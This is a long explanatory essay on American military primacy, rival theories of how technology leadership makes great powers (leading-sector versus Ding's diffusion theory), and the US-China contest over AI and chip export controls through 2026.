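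In Iraq the United States removed Saddam Hussein, wrote the first occupation laws and held elections, but it could not choose the winners. Parties with close ties to Iran, America's main rival in the region, soon dominated the government. In 2011 Iraq refused to give American troops the legal immunity that Washington wanted, so they left that December.

Afghanistan was a clearer failure. The United States had about 100,000 troops there in 2010 and 2011, but Taliban leaders could shelter in Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and controlled the main supply route. More than 2,400 American service members died over twenty years. The Taliban retook Kabul on 15 August 2021, before the last Americans left.

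The contrast with 1991 has a lot to do with aims. The coalition wanted Iraq out of Kuwait, which it could achieve by destroying an army in a desert. In 2003 the United States wanted a friendly and stable government in Baghdad, which required the cooperation of millions of Iraqis. American primacy did have some lasting results, since Kuwait is still independent and Saddam never returned to power. But it did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006 or Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014.

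### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

Germany answered the *Dreadnought* with a comparable battleship in less than three years. The American F-22, a stealth fighter, entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares these two cases and argues that copying now takes much longer because weapons are more complex and harder to imitate than they were a century ago. It rejects the common view that a rising state can save time and money by imitating the leader, and that the internet and global trade have made this easier.

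Complexity matters because every part has to work with every other. Suppose a machine fails if any one of its essential parts fails, and each part works 99.99 percent of the time. A machine with 1,000 such parts works about 90 percent of the time, but one with 10,000 works only about 37 percent of the time. The maker of a complex weapon therefore needs much more reliable parts, and must also find faults that appear only when the whole system is running. Engineers learn how to do this by building earlier weapons, and a stolen blueprint contains little of that knowledge. No single engineer understands all of a stealth fighter, so nobody could carry its design abroad from memory, as Samuel Slater did with the cotton mill.

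China had trouble with fighter engines even though its money, access to world markets and large espionage effort seemed to make imitation easy. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (Gilli and Gilli, The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. The first J-20s used Russian engines because Chinese ones weren't good enough.

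*International Security*, which published the study, also printed an exchange between the Gillis and two critics in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, argues in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that export controls and patent law also keep technology from China, so complexity may not fully explain the country's slow progress. He adds that the study contains little about the arms trade. A country that can't copy a fighter may be able to buy one, as China bought Russian Su-27s in the 1990s before making its own version.

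Another weakness of the comparison is that some of the difference between three years and twelve may come from the imitator's starting point. Germany in 1906 made more steel than Britain and had excellent engineers, while China was still a poor country when it began work on the J-20. Events since 2019 also suggest that a lag in quality may not last as long or matter as much as the study implies. China has put its own engines into the J-20 and built several hundred of them, more than the 187 production F-22s that the United States made before it stopped. In December 2024, two new Chinese stealth designs appeared in flight.

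### American primacy in 2025 and 2026

Pentagon planners in 1992 wanted no rival anywhere, but American officials no longer claim superiority everywhere. NDU Press (2022), the publisher of the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes a retreat from dominance to deterrence and quotes Jim Mattis, a former defence secretary, as saying that "every domain is contested", from the air to cyberspace. The National Security Strategy of late 2025 went further and rejected global domination as an American goal, though it still called for military "overmatch" to deter a war over Taiwan.

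By most measures the United States is still the strongest military power. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States spent 997 billion dollars on its military in 2024 and China spent 314 billion, though a dollar buys more in China. The United States has 11 large aircraft carriers, and China commissioned its third carrier in November 2025. In its December 2025 report on China, the Pentagon estimated that the country had a little over 600 nuclear warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. The American stockpile is about 3,700.

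China has more warships than the United States, with more than 370 ships and submarines to about 290, although American ships are larger on average. Its shipyards are a bigger advantage. The US Navy estimates that they can build over 200 times as much tonnage as American yards, mostly in merchant ships. In the ironclad race, Britain could let France innovate first because British yards built faster, but the United States now has the slower yards, as France did then.

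American forces can still do things against weaker states that no other country's forces can. In January 2026 they seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York, but his vice-president took over and much of his government stayed in place. For seven weeks in the spring of 2025, the United States bombed the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis agreed to leave American ships alone, but that July they sank two merchant ships that were not American.

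Scholars disagree about whether the United States is still the only superpower. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2016) expected it to remain so for a long time, partly because China had a much wider technological gap to close than earlier rising powers. Lind (2024) compares China with past great powers and concludes that it is already a second superpower. Lind has the better case if the question is whether another state can resist American orders. The Soviet Union was a superpower for decades with half of America's output and computers up to ten years behind, and China has a larger economy relative to America's and a smaller gap in computing.

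A war over Taiwan would be the hardest test of American primacy. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published the results of 24 runs of a war game in which China invades the island in 2026. The invasion failed in most runs, but the United States usually lost two aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft within weeks. The results of such games depend heavily on their assumptions, and there is little recent experience to check them against. The United States last fought an air and naval war against an equal in 1945, according to a Hoover Institution study of how to deter China.

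## How scholars have explained the link between technology and hegemony, 1973 to 2026

Americans were already arguing about the end of their primacy in the early 1970s. The United States was leaving Vietnam without a victory and had stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and West Germany and Japan were catching up with it in industry. Scholars began to ask how a state comes to lead the others and why it loses that position. Technology had a small part in their earliest answers, but it is central to the two theories that now compete. According to one, a country rises by inventing the most important new industries and keeping the profits for as long as it can. According to the other, it rises by using a new technology across its whole economy, whoever invented it.

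### Theories of decline

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country was stabilising the world economy. That required a country to keep buying foreign goods when prices fell, keep lending abroad, and lend to banks during a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to. The United States had the money but was unwilling, and in 1930 it raised its tariffs instead. Kindleberger reasoned that every country gains from open trade but would rather let another pay to maintain it, so the job falls to a country large enough to do it alone.

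Later scholars turned Kindleberger's argument into a general claim that an open world economy needs a hegemon. Keohane disputed that claim in *After Hegemony*, arguing that governments can keep useful rules in place after the state that made them has weakened. Kindleberger also left open how a state becomes strong enough to lead.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a rising state expands until controlling more would cost as much as it brings in. After that, its costs tend to grow faster than its income. It has to pay for garrisons and allies, its people get used to spending more and investing less, and foreigners learn its technology. Eventually a rival is strong enough to demand different rules, and Gilpin thought a great war usually settled the dispute.

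Gilpin also believed that success makes a country rigid. Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, quotes a later passage in which he writes that an economy well suited to one era's technology is likely to be unfit for the next. This would explain why challengers overtake leaders, but many poor countries have fallen further behind, so a late start can't be enough for a country to catch up.

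In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers five centuries, the historian Paul Kennedy argued that countries grow and adopt technology at different rates, which shifts the economic balance between them and, often decades later, the military balance. A great power that keeps its old commitments while its share of the world economy shrinks suffers from what he called imperial overstretch. He thought the United States was at risk of it, and the book became a best-seller. Within five years the Soviet Union had dissolved and Japan's boom had ended, which made the book look badly timed. The Soviet collapse fits his argument well, given how much the country had been spending on its military, but the American recovery of the 1990s is much harder to reconcile with it.

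### The leading-sector theory

Neither Gilpin nor Kennedy explained in detail how a new technology lets one economy outgrow its rivals. Modelski and Thompson, in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), tried to connect invention, war and world leadership in a single pattern. They used Kondratieff waves, surges of growth about every half century, named after a Russian economist. In their account, each surge comes from a cluster of new industries that appears first in one country.

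At first, only firms in the pioneering country can make the new product, or make it cheaply, so they can charge far more than their costs. Suppose a new machine makes a piece of cloth for 6 shillings, while everyone else's methods cost 10. The pioneers can sell just below 10 and make a profit of nearly 4 shillings per piece, or almost £2 million on ten million pieces. These profits attract investment, and the industry grows much faster than the rest of the economy.

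The government can then afford a navy to protect the trade routes, and the country's banks start lending to the rest of the world. Later, foreigners copy the machine, and competition pushes the price down to about 6 shillings. The extra profit then goes to the customers, even if the pioneers sell more cloth than before. To stay ahead, the country also has to produce the next cluster of industries.

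Ding compares this with the product life cycle, in which a firm has a short time to profit from a new product before competitors imitate it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner summarized the theory in 2001, writing that great powers had historically become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

Each lead economy has had at least two waves, with a global war between them, according to *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena*. The sectors in the table come from Thompson's later essay, *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications*.

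| Lead economy | Sectors of the first wave | Global war | Sectors of the second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Gold from Guinea | 1494–1508 | Indian pepper |
| Netherlands | Baltic and Atlantic trade | 1580–1609 | Trade with Asia |
| Britain | Trade with America and Asia, especially sugar | 1688–1713 | Trade with America and Asia |
| Britain again | Cotton, iron | 1792–1815 | Railways, steam |
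| United States | Steel, chemicals, electronics | 1914–1945 | Motor vehicles, aviation, electronics |

The essay adds a possible second American pair, beginning with information industries in 1973. Portugal is an odd member of the list because its pepper profits did not give it anything like Britain's position in 1850.

Thompson (1990), in *Long waves, technological innovation, and relative decline*, assembled growth rates for leading industries from 1760 to 1985. The timing of their growth closely matched the dates that earlier economists had proposed for long waves, though he conceded that many questions remained open. The match shows that fast-growing industries and leading economies occurred together, but not that the industries caused the leadership, since a rich country with good banks and schools might well produce both.

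Scholars also dispute the waves themselves. Thompson admits that many economists do not believe they exist, and that nearly every author who does believe in them dates them differently. Authors disagree about which industries were leading, too. The table lists chemicals as an American sector before 1914, although Germany dominated the most advanced branch of the industry.

### Diffusion instead of monopoly

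Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the leading-sector theory is wrong about where the gains come from. He proposed an alternative in his 2021 thesis and his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country becomes the leading economy by adopting a general-purpose technology in more industries, and sooner, than its rivals. Such a technology has uses in most industries and makes other inventions more valuable.

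Electricity shows why a new technology can take decades to spread through an economy. Inventors had a practical generator by 1871, but electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. The share was nearly 80 percent in 1929. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. At first many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts, which saved little. The big gain came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings and engineers who understood both electricity and the product.

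Ding argues that the obstacle is usually a shortage of people with ordinary engineering skills. One inventor can design a motor, but thousands of factories each need someone who can install it, repair it and reorganise the work around it. In his reply to reviewers of his book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*), he explains that British mechanics learned such skills at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes, and American programmers learned them through computer science degrees. Both kinds of training spread the skills well beyond a small elite.

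The Foundation for American Innovation's review *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) compares the two theories much as this table does.

| | Leading sectors | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, before foreigners copy the invention | Late, over several decades |
| What the leading country does best | Invents | Adopts |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | Across most of the economy |
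| Whose skills matter most | Outstanding scientists and inventors | Large numbers of ordinary engineers |

A technology that slightly improves many industries can add more to growth than one that greatly improves a single industry. An economy's productivity growth is roughly the sum of each industry's productivity growth multiplied by that industry's share of output. If a new industry makes up 4 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent more productive each year, it adds 0.4 percentage points to national productivity growth. A technology that raises productivity by only 1 percent a year across four-fifths of the economy adds 0.8 points.

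But a lead in diffusion is temporary too. Suppose a technology raises output per worker by 30 percent wherever firms use it. A country that uses it in 60 percent of its economy gains 18 percent, and a rival that uses it in 20 percent gains 6 percent, so the first country moves about 11 percent ahead. Once both use it everywhere, the gap disappears. The leader stays ahead only if it also adopts the next general-purpose technology faster, and Ding's mechanism does not guarantee that it will.

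### Britain, cotton and iron

Ding tested the two theories on three industrial revolutions. For the first, the leading-sector theory attributes Britain's rise to cotton. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that British cotton output grew by nearly 13 percent a year in the 1780s but by less than 7 percent in the 1790s. Economy-wide productivity and total industrial output rose quickly only decades after the introduction of the spinning jenny and the water frame. Ding concludes that cotton's rapid growth came too early to explain Britain's rise.

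Cotton's profits did not last long either. A court cancelled Arkwright's patents in 1785, and British mills competed with one another. A pound of fine yarn sold for 38 shillings in 1786 and less than 7 in 1807. Most of the gain from the new machines therefore went to buyers of the yarn, including foreigners, long before foreign mills could match Lancashire's.

The slowdown in cotton's growth is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotton made up less than 1 percent of national income around 1780 and 7 or 8 percent by 1812. An industry of that size adds more to the economy when it grows at 5 percent than a tiny one growing at 13 percent, so cotton's contribution was still rising after its growth rate had peaked.

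In his thesis, Ding considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system as general-purpose technologies and relies most on iron. British furnaces made about 70,000 tons of pig iron in 1788 and nearly 680,000 in 1830. Millwrights and machine makers used iron to replace wooden gears, frames and rollers in one trade after another. France had scientists as good as Britain's, but Britain had many more mechanics who could build and maintain such machines.

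In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) says that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity and output per person. In a well-known estimate that supports this, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey (1981) attributed about 15 percent of British productivity growth between 1780 and 1860 to cotton, but less than 2 percent to the iron industry. For Ding to be right, most of iron's effect must appear in the industries that used iron machines, including cotton, and no one has convincingly isolated that effect.

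The history of the export bans is better evidence for him. Foreigners could usually get a British machine within twenty years, yet Belgium, France, Germany and the United States needed 25 to 50 years to reach Britain's 1830 level of industrial output per head, and by then Britain had moved further ahead. If Britain's lead had depended on keeping its inventions to itself, smugglers and emigrants should have ended it much sooner.

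### German dyes and American machine tools

Germany's dye industry is one of the best examples of a country dominating a new industry built on science. William Perkin, an English student, discovered the first commercial synthetic dye in 1856 while trying to make quinine. Within a generation German firms, which employed university-trained chemists in large laboratories, had taken over the industry. In 1897 one of them, BASF, began to sell synthetic indigo, which ruined most of India's indigo growers. By 1913 Germany made over 85 percent of the world's dyes.

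Yet the United States became the leading economy. Its share of the world's manufacturing output rose from 14.7 percent in 1880 to 32 percent in 1913, while Britain's fell from 22.9 to 13.6 percent, according to figures in Thompson's essay. Ding attributes the American rise to interchangeable parts and the machine tools that made them. American arsenals had developed these tools to make muskets. Mechanics then took them to factories that made sewing machines, bicycles and finally cars. Before the First World War, American industry had about twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry.

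Other countries had invented much of the technology Americans used. In 1913 American mills made about 31 million tons of steel, compared with 18 million in Germany and 8 million in Britain, but the main steelmaking processes came from Europe. The leading-sector theory attributes leadership to a monopoly on invention, which Americans never had in steel, although its supporters can fairly point out that the United States led in steel production and that steel was a far larger industry than dyes.

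Ding's explanation of the machines is less secure. He stresses training, which the federal government had supported since 1862 by giving the states land for colleges that taught farming and mechanical skills. But American wages were also high, which made labour-saving machines more profitable than in Europe. Americans had cheap ore, coal and land, and a home market of almost 100 million people who would buy standard goods. These conditions might have produced both the machines and the demand for engineers.

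There is also a problem with timing, because machine tools can explain why American factories were ahead but do less to explain why the United States overtook Britain when it did. In 1998 the economic historian Stephen Broadberry compared output per worker in the three countries, industry by industry. American factory workers already produced about twice as much as British ones around 1870, and they still did around 1910. In the economy as a whole, American workers went from about a tenth behind British ones to nearly a fifth ahead over the same period. Most of that change came from services and from the movement of people out of farming.

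The German chemical industry also had military value, which productivity figures don't measure. Germany imported the nitrates for its explosives from Chile until the British navy cut off the supply in 1914. In 1913 BASF had opened the first plant to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and chemists could turn ammonia into nitrates. Without this process Germany would probably have run short of ammunition early in the war. The United States used the law to end Germany's control of the dye trade. During the war it seized about 4,500 German chemical patents and then sold them cheaply to a foundation that licensed them to American firms.

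### Japan's challenge

The third case is the most useful because the two theories lead to different predictions. In the late 1980s Japanese firms made about half the world's semiconductors and most of its memory chips, and they led in televisions, video recorders and other consumer electronics. If leading sectors determine which economy leads, Japan should have overtaken the United States, as many American politicians expected it to.

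Japan's total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain, fell from 2.4 percent a year between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2 percent between 1991 and 2000. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that Japanese productivity grew about as fast as American productivity in industries that made computers and communications equipment, but lagged far behind in those that used the equipment heavily, such as shops and offices. American universities had trained many more software engineers, who could adapt computers to the needs of ordinary businesses.

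Japanese share prices began to collapse in 1990 and land prices soon followed, leaving banks with bad loans for a decade. Measured productivity falls when factories stand half idle, so weak demand probably explains some of the drop to 0.2 percent. Ding's comparison between industries partly addresses this problem, since a weak national economy should also have hurt electronics makers. But these firms sold much of their output abroad, while shops and builders depended on Japanese customers and banks.

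American firms also recovered in the leading sector. They retook first place in semiconductors in 1993, and Intel and Microsoft controlled the processor and operating system in most personal computers. A leading-sector theorist could argue that the United States stayed ahead because it won the most profitable part of the industry. The gap between producers and users of computers supports Ding's explanation, but Japan's decline in electronics came too close in time to its wider stagnation to rule out the leading-sector theory.

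### The number of cases and the choice of technologies

Ding has only three cases, and he used the first two both to develop his theory and to test it, so the theory would naturally fit them. Japan is a fairer test, and two reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, praise him for including a case in which the expected change did not happen. In a statistical chapter covering many more countries, Ding also examines whether better training in software engineering goes with wider use of computers. That tests whether skills help a technology spread, but not whether its spread makes a country a great power.

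In *Research*, a page that summarises his articles, Ding adds the Soviet Union after the Second World War as an example of a state that was better at inventing technologies than at adopting them. The Soviet record with computers and photocopiers supports him, but factory managers' incentives had a lot to do with that record, and he may underrate them by putting so much weight on skills.

The choice of technologies matters more than the number of cases. Ding decides which inventions count as general-purpose after learning how each case ended. He relies on iron for Britain, machine tools for the United States and computers for the late twentieth century. If he had chosen steam for Britain, he would have to explain why most British workshops still did without it in 1830. Electricity would also fit the American case poorly, because it spread after the country had already taken the lead.

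Leading-sector theorists face the same temptation, as their conflicting lists show. Drezner complains that Ding's distinction is of little use to a government that can't tell in advance which technology will prove general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers have made some progress on this. One of them, Sergio Petralia, counts how many classes of patent use the vocabulary of a given technology. The count can identify a technology that inventors are applying widely, but it can't predict whether firms will ever gain much from it.

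In a related criticism, Wei and Solingen say that Ding does not specify which schools or associations train people best, so a reader can identify a good system only by seeing that the technology spread. Ding acknowledges the omission and suggests that decentralised systems may respond faster to new demands for skills. Researchers could study that suggestion, but it doesn't yet provide a way to identify a good system without looking at whether the technology spread.

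### Politics, population and upkeep

Drezner's harshest criticism is that Ding's book leaves out politics. New technologies create losers, who may resist them, and the benefits arrive decades after the politicians who paid for them have left office. Ding concedes that diffusion policies have a political weakness, because their benefits go to many scattered firms, while a favoured industry can organise and lobby. But he thinks his job was to find out how technology affects the great powers, and that leaders have to work out how to respond.

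Wei and Solingen add that governments sometimes deliberately obstruct a technology, and cite the Trump administration's efforts to block renewable energy. They also ask why a leading state would let its technology go abroad, as the United States did with China for several decades. Ding concentrates on domestic institutions and says little about such transfers, but his arithmetic implies that they matter, since the leader's advantage shrinks as rivals adopt the same technology.

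The political scientist David Kang thinks Japan had too few people ever to catch up with America, whatever it did with computers. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's in the 1990s. It was closer to half, as Ding points out, but Japan would still have needed about twice America's output per person to match America's total. Kang also blames Japanese governments that avoided reform. Adjusted for inflation, Japan's economy grew from 4.7 trillion dollars in 1990 to 6.2 trillion in 2019. Had it grown 3 percent a year, it would have reached about 11 trillion.

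Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent. These two figures can't come from the same measure. Japan had half as many people as America, so 85 percent of American output per person would give it only a little over 40 percent of America's total output. The 71 percent figure probably reflects market exchange rates, at which the yen was then very strong, while the figure per person probably corrects for Japan's high prices.

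The difference affects Ding's conclusion about China. He says China's output is now about 65 percent of America's, so it has further to go than Japan did at its peak. That is true at market exchange rates. Adjusted for prices, China's economy is already larger than America's, while Japan's never came close to that size. Kang's point about population therefore still holds, at least for total output. Ding's strongest reply is that a large population also costs a lot to feed and govern, which is Beckley's reason for subtracting liabilities from assets.

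Victor Seow, a historian of technology, asks how states know that a technology has really spread. Officials can count the machines factories have installed, but they have much more trouble finding out how well anybody uses or maintains them. The memory plant that Japan sold to Soviet Armenia would have counted as a successful adoption in any list of equipment, though it ran far below capacity.

### From productivity to power

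Ding explains which country becomes the most productive large economy. To explain how wealth becomes military and political power, he relies largely on Kennedy's argument that power gradually follows wealth. In the American case, it followed very slowly. The United States had a larger economy than Britain by the 1870s, but it did not agree to naval parity with Britain until 1922 or take on the role that Kindleberger described until the 1940s. Two world wars and the exhaustion of its rivals contributed as much to its rise as machine tools did.

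Some kinds of power don't depend on diffusion through the economy. Kitchener's soldiers needed better rifles than their opponents, regardless of how many British industries used similar methods. The atomic bomb gave the United States a monopoly before nuclear energy had any civilian use. In such cases a state does gain by inventing first and keeping the secret, as leading-sector theorists would expect, although the American monopoly lasted only four years. Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies change warfare more slowly and more broadly than such weapons do.

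Wei and Solingen raise one doubt about applying the diffusion theory to AI. Every technology Ding studied needed large numbers of trained people to install it, and training them took decades. An AI system that could do engineering work might help with its own adoption, in which case a country would need fewer engineers and would benefit sooner.

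## The American and Chinese pursuit of a lead in AI, 2015 to 2026

The Chinese and American governments have published plans for AI that roughly match the two theories of how a state gets ahead. Chinese plans focus mainly on using AI throughout the economy, in line with the diffusion theory. American policy since 2022 has focused more on building the best AI first and keeping the chips it requires away from China. Neither government follows its approach consistently. In November 2026 they argued over chips and held talks about the dangers of AI in the same week.

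### What each government says it wants

In May 2015 the Chinese government published *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan under which domestic firms would supply 70 percent of the country's core components and materials by 2025. Under the government's AI plan of July 2017, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 was mostly about getting people and firms to use the technology.

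Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of Congress that these programmes treat AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. China's military and security agencies also want AI. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, especially in chips.

These aims concern leadership and self-reliance, and a country could achieve all of them without controlling anyone else. But published plans are weak evidence of what a government would do with a lead, and China has exploited other countries' dependence where it could. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, though it suspended the ban a year later during a trade truce.

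American officials gave two different reasons for restricting chip exports to China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. When the Commerce Department issued the controls on 7 October, it gave a narrower reason, saying that China was using such chips for weapons and for surveillance that violated human rights. That reason would justify keeping certain chips from certain buyers, while Sullivan's would justify restricting almost anything that helps China build better AI. The controls have since moved towards Sullivan's broader aim, with some large exceptions.

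In January 2025, President Donald Trump made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI. His AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, sums up the plan's goal as "American international dominance in AI". The plan proposes faster permits for data centres, more federal investment, and government contracts only for AI that officials consider free of ideological bias. It also proposes selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, so that other countries build on American standards.

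Most of this is dominance only in the sense of a large market share. Setting standards that others follow is closer to hegemony than to global dominance. But a dominant supplier can also refuse to supply, which Britain rarely did with its telegraph cables in peacetime. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes how such refusals began in AI in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic limited its newest model, Claude Mythos, to a list of users that at first included no foreign firms or governments. When Anthropic wanted to add more users, Washington intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. Leicht adds that the Trump administration later used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic and effectively cut off global access to another model, Claude Fable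 5.

### The White House on the Industrial Revolution

The economists' paper examines whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence, like the gap that opened between industrialising countries and the rest from about 1800. It collects eight estimates of how much AI will raise total output, which range from about 1 percent to 45 percent, mostly over ten years. AI investment added to American output at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and the paper compares this with the railway boom, when railway investment peaked at 2.6 percent of output in 1854. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a contribution to growth and the second is a share of output. The economists accept that AGI, able to do every human task, would bring explosive growth, at 45 percent a year in one model, but they leave it outside the paper's scope.

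The analogy with the Great Divergence is weak evidence that the United States will dominate China. Belgium, France and Germany ended up on the winning side with Britain because they adopted British machines. The Council of Economic Advisers ranks China second on most measures of AI and the European Union third, so if the pattern repeated, China would be among the winners. Poor countries are at greater risk of falling behind. Low-income economies accounted for less than 1 percent of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, partly because they lack electricity.

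The paper also calls for "global dominance through technology exports". A country that exports technology usually gives up part of its lead in return for customers, as Britain did when its machinery exports helped other countries industrialise.

### How the chip controls work

The largest AI models need many thousands of specialised chips, which makes chips the easiest part of AI to control. The Californian company Nvidia designs the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from several countries, including some that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. American rules reach all these companies because their products depend on American software and equipment.

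Since October 2022, anyone selling China a chip above certain limits has needed an American licence. Other rules restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips, as Western rules restricted sales of machine tools in the Cold War. ASML cannot sell China its best machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese factories therefore use older machines and print the same layer several times. According to Chan, this spoils many chips and raises the cost of the rest.

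The limits on chips depend on a score, which regulators calculate by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The main limit is 4,800. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

At first the rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did the same AI arithmetic as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train a model that rivalled American ones. In October 2023 the United States dropped the data-speed condition and added a second test, which divides the score by the chip's area, to catch designs that spread the work over many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 and falls below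 both limits. It is slow at training a model but has fast memory, which matters more for running one.

The rules have changed often since then. Most of the dates below come from Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, and the H20 dates come from Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

| Date | Change in the American rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips and for advanced chipmaking machines |
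| October 2023 | Limits extended to chips redesigned to pass the first rule |
| January 2025 | Biden extends licensing to the whole world; Trump drops the plan in May |
| April 2025 | Sales of the H20 halted, then allowed again in July |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, case by case |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for chip sales to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore |

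Trump said that the government would take 25 percent of the money from the H200 sales. Britain's ban on exporting machinery had also added about 25 percent to the price, which went to smugglers instead of the government.

### Smuggled, rented, licensed and home-made chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's, which implies that China had roughly 9 percent of the world total.

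Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling into China in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing, equal to almost 300,000 H100s, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The first method gave a middle estimate of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Both methods used some of the same press reports, and the first relies on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, so their agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total for the country that its analysts trust only to within a factor of ten.

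Enforcement of the export controls has been thin. The United States had eight export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Mint. One of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia that December to check on a company's Nvidia servers. Prosecutors say that the company had already sent servers worth at least $510 million to China, and that the officer saw dummies bearing stickers peeled off the real servers.

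A Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, so no chip had to cross the Chinese border. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad supply 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips 22 percent. If these estimates are right, nearly half of that computing power comes through channels that American rules now forbid or restrict.

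Under the November 2026 rule, foreign data centres with large Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers. An exemption for commercial uses such as social media will be hard to apply, because Alibaba and ByteDance both run shops and video apps and build advanced AI models. People in the industry told the Journal that some small operators may find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China.

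The United States has also licensed chip exports on a scale comparable to the smuggling. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved the export of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Reuters. If these were all H200s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s, they would exceed Epoch AI's middle estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. The approved chips may not all reach China, which restricted imports of the H20 soon after the United States had allowed them again.

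China has replaced some American chips with its own. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese firms had 41 percent, about half of it Huawei's. Chan argues that the American export controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. Opponents of Britain's ban on machinery exports made the same argument. The evidence for Chan's argument is mixed, because China's own import restrictions also helped Huawei.

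The substitutes are also much weaker. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Huawei plans to make 750,000 units of its newest chip in 2026, which at that ratio would equal 94,000 to 150,000 of Nvidia's. He cites a similar estimate of 62,000 to 160,000, against 6.89 million for the United States, which would put Huawei's output of computing power at only 1 or 2 percent of America's.

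### The size of the lead in 2026

American models lead Chinese ones by roughly six months, according to researchers in both countries cited by Mint. In a comparison published in January 2026, Epoch AI put the average lead since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

A six-month lead means more when AI improves faster. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a finding that the length of task an AI can complete had doubled every seven months for six years. At that rate, a model six months behind can do tasks about 55 percent as long as the leader can. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at 4.2 months. At that faster rate, a model six months behind could do tasks about 37 percent as long.

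Chinese models are close behind partly because their developers train them on large numbers of answers from American models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported Chinese distillation campaigns. A laboratory that relied on distillation alone could follow closely but would struggle to overtake. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, since Chinese researchers also publish innovations of their own, such as DeepSeek's method for processing long texts with less computation.

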